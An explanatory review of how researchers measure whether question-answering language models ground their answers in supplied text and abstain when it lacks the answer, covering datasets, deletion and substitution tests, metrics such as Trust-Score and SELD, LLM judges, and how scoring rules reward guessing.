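# Measuring groundedness and abstention in question-answering models without annotated unanswerable examples

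## What do groundedness and abstention mean in question answering?

In question answering, an answer is grounded if the supplied text supports it. A model abstains when it declines to answer because the answer is missing or too uncertain. Groundedness and abstention both matter whenever a language model works from documents, such as when a company connects one to its manuals and wants answers that a reader can find there.

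To measure whether a model abstains when it should, researchers need questions that the text does not answer. Writing these by hand is slow and expensive, and many large datasets contain none, so researchers have tried alternatives. Some take answerable questions and delete the evidence from the text, some look for a signal in the model's confidence or internal state, and some train a model to imitate a copy of itself that is instructed to abstain.

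### Answering from a supplied text

In the simplest setting, reading comprehension, the model receives a question and a passage or set of passages, called the context. Some systems can only answer by copying a stretch of words from the context, while current language models write the answer freely.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which a search component, the retriever, chooses the context. The retriever searches Wikipedia, split into 21 million chunks of 100 words each, and passes the best few to a generator, a language model that writes the answer. The system therefore has two stores of knowledge, the searchable index and the generator's parametric memory, which is whatever the model absorbed in training and holds in its parameters. The finished answer does not show which store it came from.

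In an invented example, passage A reads "Ida Venn wrote *Grey Harbour*" and passage B reads "Ida Venn was born in Bergen." The question is where the author of *Grey Harbour* was born. The passages establish the answer only when combined, so they are the supporting passages and the question is a supported question. If the retriever misses passage B, the question becomes unanswerable from what remains. The retriever may also return a distractor, a passage on a related subject that does not support the answer. Passage C, "Ida Venn studied in Oslo," is a distractor because it names a city but does not state where she was born.

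### Four possible outcomes

| Context | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | "Bergen" | Grounded correct answer |
| A only | "Bergen" | Correct answer from memory, without support |
| A and C | "Oslo" | Wrong answer |
| A and C | "The passages do not give her birthplace" | Abstention |

The second row assumes that Ida Venn appeared in the model's training data. A scorer who only compares the response with the reference answer would give the first two rows the same mark. The abstention in the last row is correct, but the same reply would be a false abstention if the model were given passages A and B, because that context answers the question.

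*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) measures groundedness by asking human judges whether an identified source supports what a model has written. This judgement doesn't establish whether the answer is true or whether the model used the source to produce it. If passage B is mistaken and Venn was born in Stavanger, "Bergen" is grounded but false. A model could also write "Bergen" from memory without using passage B, and the answer would still be grounded. *ContextCite* (2024) therefore separates sources that support a statement from sources that led the model to produce it.

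What counts as abstention also varies between studies. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), defines it as refusing to answer a query, and includes partial forms in which the model declines and then guesses anyway. In *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) train their model to produce one fixed sentence, "Insufficient information." *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) accepts any response that avoids a direct answer, including one that mainly expresses uncertainty. A reply such as "The passages don't give it, but perhaps Bergen" could therefore count as an abstention in one study and as an answer in another.

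### Three senses of "unanswerable"

Researchers call a question "unanswerable" in at least three situations. The text may lack the answer, as when passage B is missing. The model may not have learned the answer, which depends on the model and can change with the next version. Or nobody may know the answer, for example if Ida Venn was a foundling and no record of her birth exists.

Kirichenko and colleagues call a context underspecified if a fuller one would make the question answerable, and call the answer unknown if no further detail would help. *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (2024) makes the same distinction between earlier work, which studied questions that the given context cannot answer, and later work, which studied questions that have no definitive answer.

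SelfAware, the dataset that accompanies *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), belongs to the later group. Its makers collected 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three analysts all independently judged unanswerable, such as whether we are alone in the universe. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023) collects similar questions, along with questions about future events and questions that rest on a false assumption.

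The second sense is easy to confuse with the other two, because a model that doesn't know the answer to an answerable question may give a wrong one. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) distinguishes this mistake from answering a question that has no answer, and argues that a single confidence score does not capture both. Five models answered between 28% and 42% of SelfAware's answerable questions correctly, and their other answers to those questions were mistakes of the first kind. These experiments use questions without context, so the results need a separate check before anyone applies them to a missing passage.

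Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets and found that the models handled questions with unknown answers fairly well but struggled in every other category, including contexts that lacked a needed detail. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are dated. Still, a good score on questions with unknown answers should not be taken as evidence of how a model handles contexts with missing information.

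The first sense is the relevant one for groundedness. A question is unanswerable if the supplied context does not establish its answer, even if the model learned the answer in training.

### Two rules for answering

That definition goes with a strict rule that the model should answer only from the text. Li and colleagues write the rule as a function *s*(*C*, *g*), which equals 1 if context *C* contains sufficient correct support for the answer *g*, and 0 if it does not. The model should give *g* when *s*(*C*, *g*) is 1 and abstain when it is 0. It may use memory to interpret a passage, but not as a basis for answering. Given passage A alone, the model should abstain even if it learned about Ida Venn from ten biographies in training.

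*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a looser ideal, in which the model answers correctly if the context and its own knowledge together suffice, and abstains otherwise. Under this rule, answering "Bergen" from passage A alone is a success.

The choice of rule determines whether a correct answer that the documents don't support counts as a success or an error. Lewis and colleagues found that their system answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved document contained the answer. They reported this as an advantage, since a system that can only copy from the documents would score zero in those cases. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Under the strict rule, most of these answers are errors even though they are correct. Memory may not explain all of them, because some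 correct answers remained after Joren and colleagues set aside the questions that a model could answer with no context. An incomplete passage can apparently help a model reach an answer it would otherwise miss.

The right rule depends on the use. The strict rule lets a reader check each answer against the passages, but it rejects correct answers that the passages don't support. The looser rule accepts those answers, but the reader must then trust the model's memory, which may be wrong or out of date. The strict rule is more practical for measurement because a question's label depends only on the question and its context, whereas under the looser rule it would also depend on the model.

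Even under the strict rule, people can disagree about what counts as support. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if some plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. Applying this definition doesn't require the reference answer, and the context may support an answer that is false. But the links have to be in the text. The sentence "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not settle where Bob was born. Contradictory passages are harder to judge. Suppose that passage D, "Ida Venn was born in Stavanger," is added to passages A and B. Joren and colleagues allow that a contradictory context may be insufficient, so abstaining could be correct by their definition. Li and colleagues would count it as an error, because they train their model to answer "Bergen" here and do not consider disagreement alone a reason to refuse.

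### What the datasets label

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) is the usual starting point. For its first version, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (*SQuAD*, 2016) had crowdworkers write more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a segment of the passage, so this version, now known as SQuAD 1.1, has only answerable questions. A model can do well on it by picking the words that look most related to the question, without checking that they answer it.

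Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, removed that guarantee. They paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions with no answer in the paragraph, and combined them with the old ones to make SQuAD 2.0. Each new question had to mention things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which is the plausible wrong answer. The researchers inspected 100 of the new questions and found that 93 were unanswerable.

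The best architecture the researchers tested had an F1 score, which measures the overlap in words between a response and the reference answer, of 86 on SQuAD 1.1 and 66 after training and testing on SQuAD 2.0. Human scores fell only from 91.2 to 89.5. A program that always abstained would have scored 48.9 on SQuAD 2.0. But Asai and Choi (2021), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, noted that several models had passed human performance on SQuAD 2.0 by January 2021.

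Asai and Choi focused on unanswerable questions that nobody wrote on purpose. In Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries that annotators try to answer from a Wikipedia page, about half the training questions have no answer label. A classifier that saw only the question could separate answerable from unanswerable questions with 72.7% accuracy on Natural Questions and 63.0% on SQuAD 2.0, where crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions. Models that also saw the text reached 82.5% and 94.1%, respectively. The crowdworkers' questions are therefore harder to identify from their wording alone, but much easier once the model has the short passage. In Natural Questions, some queries lack an answer label because they came with the wrong page, some because they rest on a false premise, and some because the annotator overlooked the answer.

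*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) labels evidence instead. It contains 112,779 questions, most of which require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, and crowdworkers marked the sentences needed for each answer. In one version of the task, the model receives the two supporting paragraphs shuffled together with eight distractors. Many questions, like the *Grey Harbour* example, require the reader to identify a linking person or thing (here Ida Venn) and then look up a fact about it. Every question has an answer, but one can create a question without support by removing the passages that contain the marked sentences.

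The link between question and text is looser in *TriviaQA*. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected 95,000 questions and answers from trivia enthusiasts, then searched for documents. They used distant supervision, which assumes that a document answers the question if it contains the answer string. This method would accept "*Grey Harbour* was first printed in Bergen" as evidence of where the author was born. In a sample, the evidence did answer the question for 79.7% of questions with Wikipedia documents and 75.4% of those with web documents. A study that treats every TriviaQA document as support would therefore be wrong in about one case out of four or five.

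A second weakness of TriviaQA for this purpose is that models have memorized the answers. In *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) gave several models the TriviaQA questions without any documents, and the scores did not fall significantly. Their own dataset, RepLiQA, has about 90,000 questions on documents that people invented for it, and annotators tagged about a fifth of the questions as unanswerable from the document.

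Two more datasets recur in this research. MuSiQue, by Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), combines simple questions into about 25,000 harder ones. Its full version pairs each harder question with an unanswerable counterpart, whose context lacks the answer to one of the simple questions. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) generated 2WikiMultiHopQA from templates. It has 192,606 questions, with the supporting sentences marked and the chain of facts behind each answer.

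### Where labels enter

An annotated unanswerable example is a question and context that a person has written or labelled as unanswerable. A constructed negative is an unanswerable example that a program has made from an answerable question, like the twins in MuSiQue. A method described as working "without annotated unanswerable examples" may still use them, because researchers can introduce labels when they train the model, when they choose the threshold at which it abstains, or when they test it.

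The original SQuAD 2.0 experiments used annotated unanswerable questions at every stage. The models trained on 43,498 of them and learned to estimate the probability that a question has no answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues then chose the cut-off for that probability that gave the best F1 on a development set with 5,945 more, and tested the models on a set with another 4,332.

Li and colleagues make unanswerable examples from existing questions, so nobody has to write new ones. They delete a question's supporting documents, leave the distractors, and train the model to abstain on the result. Abstention is then an ordinary output, so there is no threshold to choose. The method still requires a dataset with labels that identify the supporting documents.

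Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions and one worked example, and asked it to judge whether a context was sufficient. This took no training, but they had to label 115 cases by hand to measure the accuracy of the judgements, which was 93%. Wagner looks for the decision inside the model, which also requires labels, because a simple classifier has to learn from labelled questions how to read the model's internal state. In one experiment, Wagner split the labelled questions into four parts, to train the classifier, choose the threshold, certify an upper limit on the error rate, and test the result.

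A method can therefore meet the condition at one stage but not the next. If it trains only on answerable questions but sets its threshold on the SQuAD 2.0 development set, it still uses several thousand annotated examples. Doing without them is riskiest in testing, because if the same program generates the training and test negatives, a high score may only mean that the model has learned to recognise that program's deletions.

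## How can one tell whether an answer comes from the supplied text?

The standard scores for question answering compare a response with a reference answer. Exact match is 1 if the two strings are the same after minor clean-up, such as lowercasing and removing punctuation, and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It equals 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of the response's words that appear in the reference, and recall *R* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response.

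Neither calculation uses the context, so a model that answers "Bergen" from memory gets full marks in the *Grey Harbour* example. The sentence "She was born in Bergen" has a precision of 1/5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is only 0.33, even if the model took the answer from passage B.

Recall can even reward a model for answering from memory. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, consider reference answers made up of several claims. If the documents contain only two of three claims, a model that keeps to the documents can reach a recall of at most 2/3, while a model that adds the third from memory can reach 1. The researchers also looked at questions for which the documents contained none of the reference claims. For such questions in ASQA, a dataset of factual questions with long answers, an average of 12.7%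 of the claims in GPT-4's answers matched the reference, although the prompt had told the model to refuse.

To measure groundedness, researchers therefore either check a finished answer against the text, or change the text and see whether the answer changes.

### Checking support after the fact

The crudest check, used in TriviaQA, is to search the documents for the answer string, but this can produce chance matches. In an example from Song and colleagues, the question is how many state parks Virginia has and the reference answer is 38, but the only 38 in the retrieved document refers to miles of the Appalachian Trail.

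An entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text (the premise) supports another (the hypothesis), can catch this error. Song and colleagues use one called TRUE, with the document as the premise and the question joined to its answer as the hypothesis. TRUE classifies the Virginia document as not supporting the answer. To save computation, they run it only when the string search finds a match. A document that spells the number out as "thirty-eight" would therefore count as lacking the answer, so their labels probably overstate how many questions are unanswerable.

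The same kind of classifier can check citations if the model has to cite documents after each statement. Citation recall is the share of statements that the cited documents, taken together, support. Citation precision is meant to penalise unnecessary citations. A citation lowers precision only if its document does not support the statement and the other cited documents do. An irrelevant citation that is the only one for its statement therefore lowers recall but not precision.

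### Trust-Score

Song and colleagues combine these checks in Trust-Score, the average of three F1 scores:

- Grounded-refusal F1 measures whether the model answers and refuses the right questions. It is the mean of two F1 scores, one for refusals and one for answers.
- Answer-correctness F1 measures how many of the reference claims the model gives, counting only claims that the documents support. The total is divided by the number of questions answered for precision, and by the number of answerable questions for recall.
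- Citation F1 combines citation precision and citation recall, over the answered questions.

Suppose a model receives ten questions, six of them answerable from the documents. It answers five of the six, four correctly and one wrongly, and refuses the sixth. It also answers two of the four unanswerable questions and refuses the other two. Each answer is one statement with one citation, and the citation supports the statement only in the four correct answers.

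| Component | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 2/3 | 2/4 | 0.57 |
| Answers | 5/7 | 5/6 | 0.77 |
| **Grounded refusal** (mean of the two above) | | | 0.67 |
| **Answer correctness** | 4/7 | 4/6 | 0.62 |
| **Citations** | 7/7 | 4/7 | 0.73 |

The Trust-Score is the mean of the three components in bold, 0.67. The three unsupported citations cost nothing in precision, because each stands alone.

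Trust-Score's components are more informative than their average, which can hide a complete failure to abstain. ASQA's test set has 610 answerable and 338 unanswerable questions, so a model that answers all of them gets an F1 of 0 for refusals and 78.3 for answers, which average to a grounded-refusal F1 of 39.15. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama 3.1 that answered every question. Its Trust-Score was still 54.5, mostly because its citation F1 was 77.0.

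A more basic limitation is that a citation can support an answer that the model did not take from the cited document. In PostCite, one of the methods that Song and colleagues tested, the model answers without any documents, and a search program then attaches the most similar ones as citations. With Llama 3 8B, this produced a citation F1 of 28 on ASQA. That score is poor, but it is above zero even though the model used none of the cited documents to write its answers.

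### Language models as judges

Entailment models assess one statement at a time. For longer responses, researchers now often ask a large language model to judge the whole answer. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) includes one such prompt, which defines groundedness as how well the input supports a summary and calls for a score from 1 to 5.

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark uses a stricter procedure, described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025). Each prompt contains a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Judge models first disqualify any response that does not fulfil the request, which prevents a model from scoring well with short, evasive replies. They then count a response as accurate only if the document supports all of it. The final score combines the judgments of several models because a single judge may be biased.

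*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 15 models on the second version of this benchmark and on a separate test of factual questions that the models had to answer from memory. Six of the models are shown here.

| Model | Grounding (%) | Memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 |
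| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score of the 15 models, but it still went beyond its document or failed to fulfil the request about a quarter of the time. Models that knew more facts did not reliably stay closer to the text. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on memory but 5 points lower on grounding. The developers have since released newer models, so the table is better evidence of how the two abilities relate than of how current models rank.

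These scores depend on how accurate the judges are. Two studies from late 2026 compared GPT-5.4 as a judge with human raters. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) evaluates a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy, on a scale from 0 to 2. For groundedness, the human raters gave an average score of 1.63 and GPT-5.4 gave 1.67. But the weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.40. The averages can match despite such disagreement because two raters who each fail one answer out of ten have the same average even if they fail different answers. For correctness, GPT-5.4 was more lenient than the human raters, and kappa was 0.14.

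*GeopoliticalQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about intelligence reports, gives a more favourable result. Pooled over six aspects of quality, GPT-5.4's scores exactly matched those of three human analysts in 80%, 75% and 63% of cases respectively. The analysts' average agreement with one another ranged from 69% to 79%, so the judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed among themselves. On overall quality, however, the highest rank correlation was only 0.43 between the judge and an analyst, and 0.42 between two analysts. Exact agreement can be high despite a low rank correlation when most answers receive the same score.

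Together, the two studies suggest that a judge is good enough to compare systems on average but much less dependable on a single answer. Judges also make systematic errors. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) cites evidence that their scores depend on how wordy an answer is and where it appears in the prompt. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes one remedy, a judge called FaithJudge that receives human-annotated examples of unsupported statements. This improves the judging but brings back some of the human labelling that automatic evaluation was supposed to avoid.

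### Changing the text

Even a perfect judge could establish only that the text supports the answer. To find out whether the model used the text, one has to change the text and run the model again. The table shows the expected results in the *Grey Harbour* example for a model that relies on passage B and for one that has memorized the answer.

| Change to passages A and B | Model relies on B | Model relies on memory |
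|---|---|---|
| None | "Bergen" | "Bergen" |
| Delete the birthplace from B | Abstains | "Bergen" |
| Replace "Bergen" with "Stavanger" in B | "Stavanger" | "Bergen" |

Deletion and substitution need no annotated unanswerable examples, because each compares the model's response with its earlier response. The researcher only has to know which words to change. HotpotQA's sentence labels identify the sentences to delete, and the reference answer identifies the words to replace.

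Substitution gives clearer evidence than deletion that a model used the passage. A model that switches to "Stavanger" almost certainly took the answer from the passage, whereas one that stops answering "Bergen" after a deletion may only have reacted to a shorter or stranger text. But substitution also makes the passage conflict with what the model learned in training. A model could process the new sentence, give more weight to its training, and still answer "Bergen."

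Duplicate evidence can make both tests unreliable. If another passage also gives Bergen as Venn's birthplace, a model that relies entirely on the text may still answer "Bergen". Researchers therefore have to find every sentence that supports the answer, and the dataset's labels may not mark them all.

### Silent evidence loss

Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, used deletion to study context compression, in which a program shortens a long text before a model reads it. The usual safeguard is to check that the model gives the same answer from the short version as from the full one. Lei and Liu point out that a model can give the same answer even when compression has removed the evidence for it, which they call silent evidence loss. Suppose a travel guide to the United States says to drive on the right, and the compressor drops that sentence. One model may still answer "the right" by default, so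 the shortened text passes the check, but a second model given the same text may guess "the left."

To measure whether answers come from the supplied text, researchers took 2,414 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and made two edits to each context. One edit deleted a supporting sentence. The other, a control, deleted a sentence from the same paragraph that was not marked as support and had the same number of tokens. The control matters because any deletion can disturb a model's output. A method that only detects missing text will treat the two edits alike.

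In preliminary data, the answer stayed the same after both deletions in 63–78% of pairs. Some of those answers may still have been supported, because a supporting sentence is not always necessary. Lei and Liu therefore also used MuSiQue, which pairs answerable and unanswerable contexts. They tested four open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they considered only the questions that it answered correctly with the full context and for which it also gave a usable answer with the unanswerable one. Depending on the model, 18.3–22.4% of these questions received the same correct answer with both contexts.

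Those answers break the strict rule, though a few may only appear to because the examples are mislabeled. MuSiQue reports a manual check that confirmed the labels of 45 out of 50 examples.

Memory seems to explain only a small part of silent evidence loss. Lei and Liu examined 751 pairs from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA in which the deletion had removed the only mention of the answer or of a linking person or thing, but the model's answer had not changed. When asked the same questions without any context, the models answered correctly in only 87 cases. The remaining text may often be enough for a guess. Without passage A, which names Ida Venn as the author of *Grey Harbour*, the context no longer establishes the answer, but "Bergen" is still the only birthplace in the text, so a model could pick it without knowing who wrote the book.

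### Looking beyond the answer

Since the answer often stays the same, Lei and Liu compare the alternatives that the model did not choose. Before it writes the first token of an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Their detector, SELD, takes the logarithms of these probabilities for the original context and for the edited one, and subtracts the mean from each list. If the resulting lists are the vectors *o* and *x*, the score is

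SELD = 1 − (*x* · *o*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*o*‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The score is 0 if the model's preferences have the same pattern in both cases, and it rises as the patterns diverge. A uniform change in confidence stretches or shrinks a vector without turning it, so it doesn't affect the score.

Lei and Liu then looked at pairs where the answer was the same after the evidence deletion and after its control, and measured how often each method scored the evidence deletion higher. Guessing would give 50%. SELD scored it higher in 82.7% of pairs, and Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, did so in 70.3%. The drop in the probability of the original answer, which is close to what ContextCite measures, did so in only 53.9%. Most of the useful signal came from unlikely tokens, and SELD did just as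 well when Lei and Liu left out the 1,000 most probable tokens.

The advantage also held for text from real compressors. When LLMLingua-2, which drops individual words, kept half of the text, SELD ranked the loss of evidence above an equally long control in 83.2% of cases.

Some of this success may come from the deleted sentence being relevant to the question. Given only the question and the deleted sentence, a reranker (a model trained to score how relevant a text is to a query) identified the evidence deletion in 75.7% of pairs. SELD beat the reranker by 7 points, a real lead but much smaller than its lead over guessing.

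SELD produces a score without training or labels, but Lei and Liu needed the marked supporting sentences to test it. It requires the original context and access to the model's full list of probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. It ranks two edits of the same context, so it does not by itself supply a cut-off for deciding that a text lacks the evidence. When a compressed text has made the model lose the answer altogether, comparing the answers works better.

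### Puzzles with a missing example

*Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) applies deletion to puzzles whose text should be the only source of the answer. It uses 53 problems from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. In each puzzle, the solver gets an average of 16 sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and has to translate new ones.

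An example's Question Damage Score is the number of questions that need at least one word found in that example and no other. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only the third example contains the word *hoti* ("is"), and two of the questions require it, so that example scores at least 2. Majmudar and Filatova calculate the score from the puzzle and its answer key before running any model, so nobody has to label a question as unanswerable.

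They then created a twin of each puzzle by removing the example with the highest score. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, this made at least one question unanswerable by their criterion. The other seven had enough repetition that every question stayed answerable whichever single example was removed. For comparison, they also made a version of each puzzle with a randomly chosen example removed.

GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash received all three versions, with instructions to use only the supplied examples and write "N/A" if these were insufficient. Across the 106 shortened puzzles, GPT-5.4 never abstained because of a deletion, and Gemini did so twice. Claude did so 21 times, but almost as often after a random deletion (10) as after a targeted one (11), so its abstentions were not specific to the loss of needed information.

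Accuracy fell only slightly after the targeted deletion. Among the puzzles each model attempted, Gemini's average dropped from 74.7% to 70.4%, and GPT-5.4's from 43.3% to 41.5%. Small drops are to be expected, since one missing example usually affects only some of a puzzle's questions.

Majmudar and Filatova compared individual puzzles with their shortened versions. Gemini, acting as a judge with the answer key, had rated some of the shortened versions unsolvable. For 21 of the 53 puzzles, it did at least as well on such a version as on the original, and for seven of those it did better. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70% to 90% when they removed an example it had judged essential.

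These results are consistent with the models answering from memory, since the puzzles and their solutions are public, but two limitations weaken this evidence. Each model attempted each version only once, so some changes may be due to chance. The scores also cover whole puzzles, so a model can match its earlier score by doing well on the questions that the deletion didn't affect.

The Question Damage Score can also overstate the damage. It treats anything between two spaces as a word, so it misses cases where a solver could rebuild a lost form from a stem and an ending found elsewhere. Majmudar and Filatova used the three models as judges to check for this. Gemini agreed that 33 of the 46 damaged puzzles were unsolvable, Claude agreed on 28, and GPT-5.4 on 23. Without experts in dozens of languages, it is hard to say how many of the disagreements are mistakes by the judges and how many are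 puzzles that are still solvable. Newly written puzzles would at least rule out memorised solutions. Scoring only the questions that depend on the missing example would show whether the models answered them correctly.

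## How is abstention scored, and what does it cost in accuracy?

The number of abstentions means little unless we know which questions the model declined, as Claude's results on the linguistics puzzles illustrate. Researchers therefore count abstentions separately for answerable and unanswerable questions.

Suppose a model receives 200 questions, half of them unanswerable from the context, with these results:

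| Questions | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 70 | 15 | 15 | 100 |
| Unanswerable | 0 | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Under the strict rule, all 40 answers to unanswerable questions count as wrong.

### Rates, precision and recall

Let *A* be the number of answerable questions and *U* the number of unanswerable ones. Let *c* be the number of correct abstentions (60 here) and *f* the number of false abstentions (15). The last column of the next table gives the scores of a program that abstains on every question.

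| Measure | Formula | Model | Always abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported-answer rate | (*U* − *c*)/*U* | 40% | 0% |
| False-abstention rate | *f*/*A* | 15% | 100% |
| Abstention precision (*P*) | *c*/(*c* + *f*) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Abstention recall (*R*) | *c*/*U* | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Abstention F1 | 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The model answers 70 questions correctly, yet its abstention F1 is barely higher than that of a program that always abstains. On any test split evenly between answerable and unanswerable questions, such a program has an F1 of 2/3, because its precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1. Abstention F1 also does not depend on whether the answers are correct, so the model would still score 0.69 if all 85 of its answers to answerable questions were wrong.

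SQuAD 2.0 uses a different F1, which does take the answers into account by measuring their word overlap with the reference. On an unanswerable question, Rajpurkar and colleagues give an abstention 1 point and any other response 0. On an answerable question, an abstention gets 0 because it shares no words with the reference. Always abstaining therefore earns an F1 equal to the percentage of unanswerable questions, which is 48.9 on the test set (4,332 of 8,862).

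Kirichenko and colleagues report mainly abstention recall, because the models they tested generally had high precision. This is reasonable for models that seldom abstain, but recall is a poor way to judge a method that makes a model abstain more, since it can rise just because the model declines more questions, answerable or not.

*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) instead uses "precision" to mean the share of a model's answers that are correct. By that definition, the model in the example has a precision of 70/125, or 56%, although its abstention precision is 80%.

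Their experiments give an early measure of how much accuracy models lose by abstaining more. They used multiple-choice questions with an "I don't know/none of the above" option, and made half of them unanswerable by replacing the correct option with a wrong one. On 900 questions about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India, they compared a plain prompt with one that strongly urged the model to abstain when unsure. With the second prompt, GPT-4 Turbo abstained on 62.2% of the unanswerable questions, up from 32.8%, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 48.0% to 38.4%. Whether the extra abstention is worth the lost accuracy depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

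### When a guess is worth making

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs *k* points. If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*).

This is greater than 0, the score for abstaining, when *p*(1 + *k*) > *k*. The model should therefore answer when

*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

With a penalty of *k* = 3, the threshold is 3/4. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2 points. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 1/2, and a penalty of 9 gives 9/10.

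For a model that must answer from a text, *p* includes the chance that the text contains the answer. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the passages give Ida Venn's birthplace, and a 90% chance that the model picks the right city if they do. Then *p* is 0.72, and the model should abstain when *k* = 3. The formula penalises both kinds of error equally, although a developer can set a separate limit for each.

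The model in the example gives 70 correct answers and 55 wrong ones, so it scores 70 − 55*k* points, which is 15 if *k* = 1 and −95 if *k* = 3. Always abstaining scores 0, so the model is worth using only if the penalty for an error is less than about 1.27 points.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

When *k* = 0, the threshold is 0 and even a wild guess is worth making. Most benchmarks score answers this way, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know." Abstaining is then never the best response, because whatever a model believes about the question, at least one possible answer has some chance of earning the point and an abstention has none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring helps explain why models still state falsehoods with confidence.

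When a benchmark gives abstentions no more credit than wrong answers, a model that guesses when unsure will score higher than one that knows the same things but admits it is unsure. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they select for guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for expressing uncertainty. Giving a model a search tool does not remove the incentive, because a guess still scores better than an abstention whenever the search fails.

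The same problem arises in training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards often worsens a model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches how often it is right.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.) The proof establishes the best strategy under right-or-wrong grading, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from that grading.

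SQuAD 2.0 is a partial exception, because it gives a point for a correct abstention, which weakens the incentive to guess but doesn't remove it. Let *s* be the probability that the context answers the question, and *r* the probability that the model's answer is right if it does. Under exact match, answering scores *sr* on average and abstaining scores 1 − *s*. If *s* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.8, answering scores 0.48 and abstaining scores 0.40, so a model that maximises its score should answer, even though its answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

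### What fewer errors cost

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, measured the trade-off on four leading models from late 2025. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions without context. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, its first answer counted; otherwise, it abstained.

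The paper reports the share of correct answers and the score with a penalty of 1, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. Subtracting the score from the share of correct answers gives the share of wrong answers, to within about a point because of rounding.

| Model | Correct (%), before → after | Wrong (%), before → after | Abstained (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
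| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

For every model, the consistency check prevented more errors than correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by 10 points and its error rate fell by 19, so the check improves its score if the penalty for an error is more than about half the credit for a correct answer. The break-even penalty was even lower for the other three models. All four would still score lower on a leaderboard that reports only accuracy.

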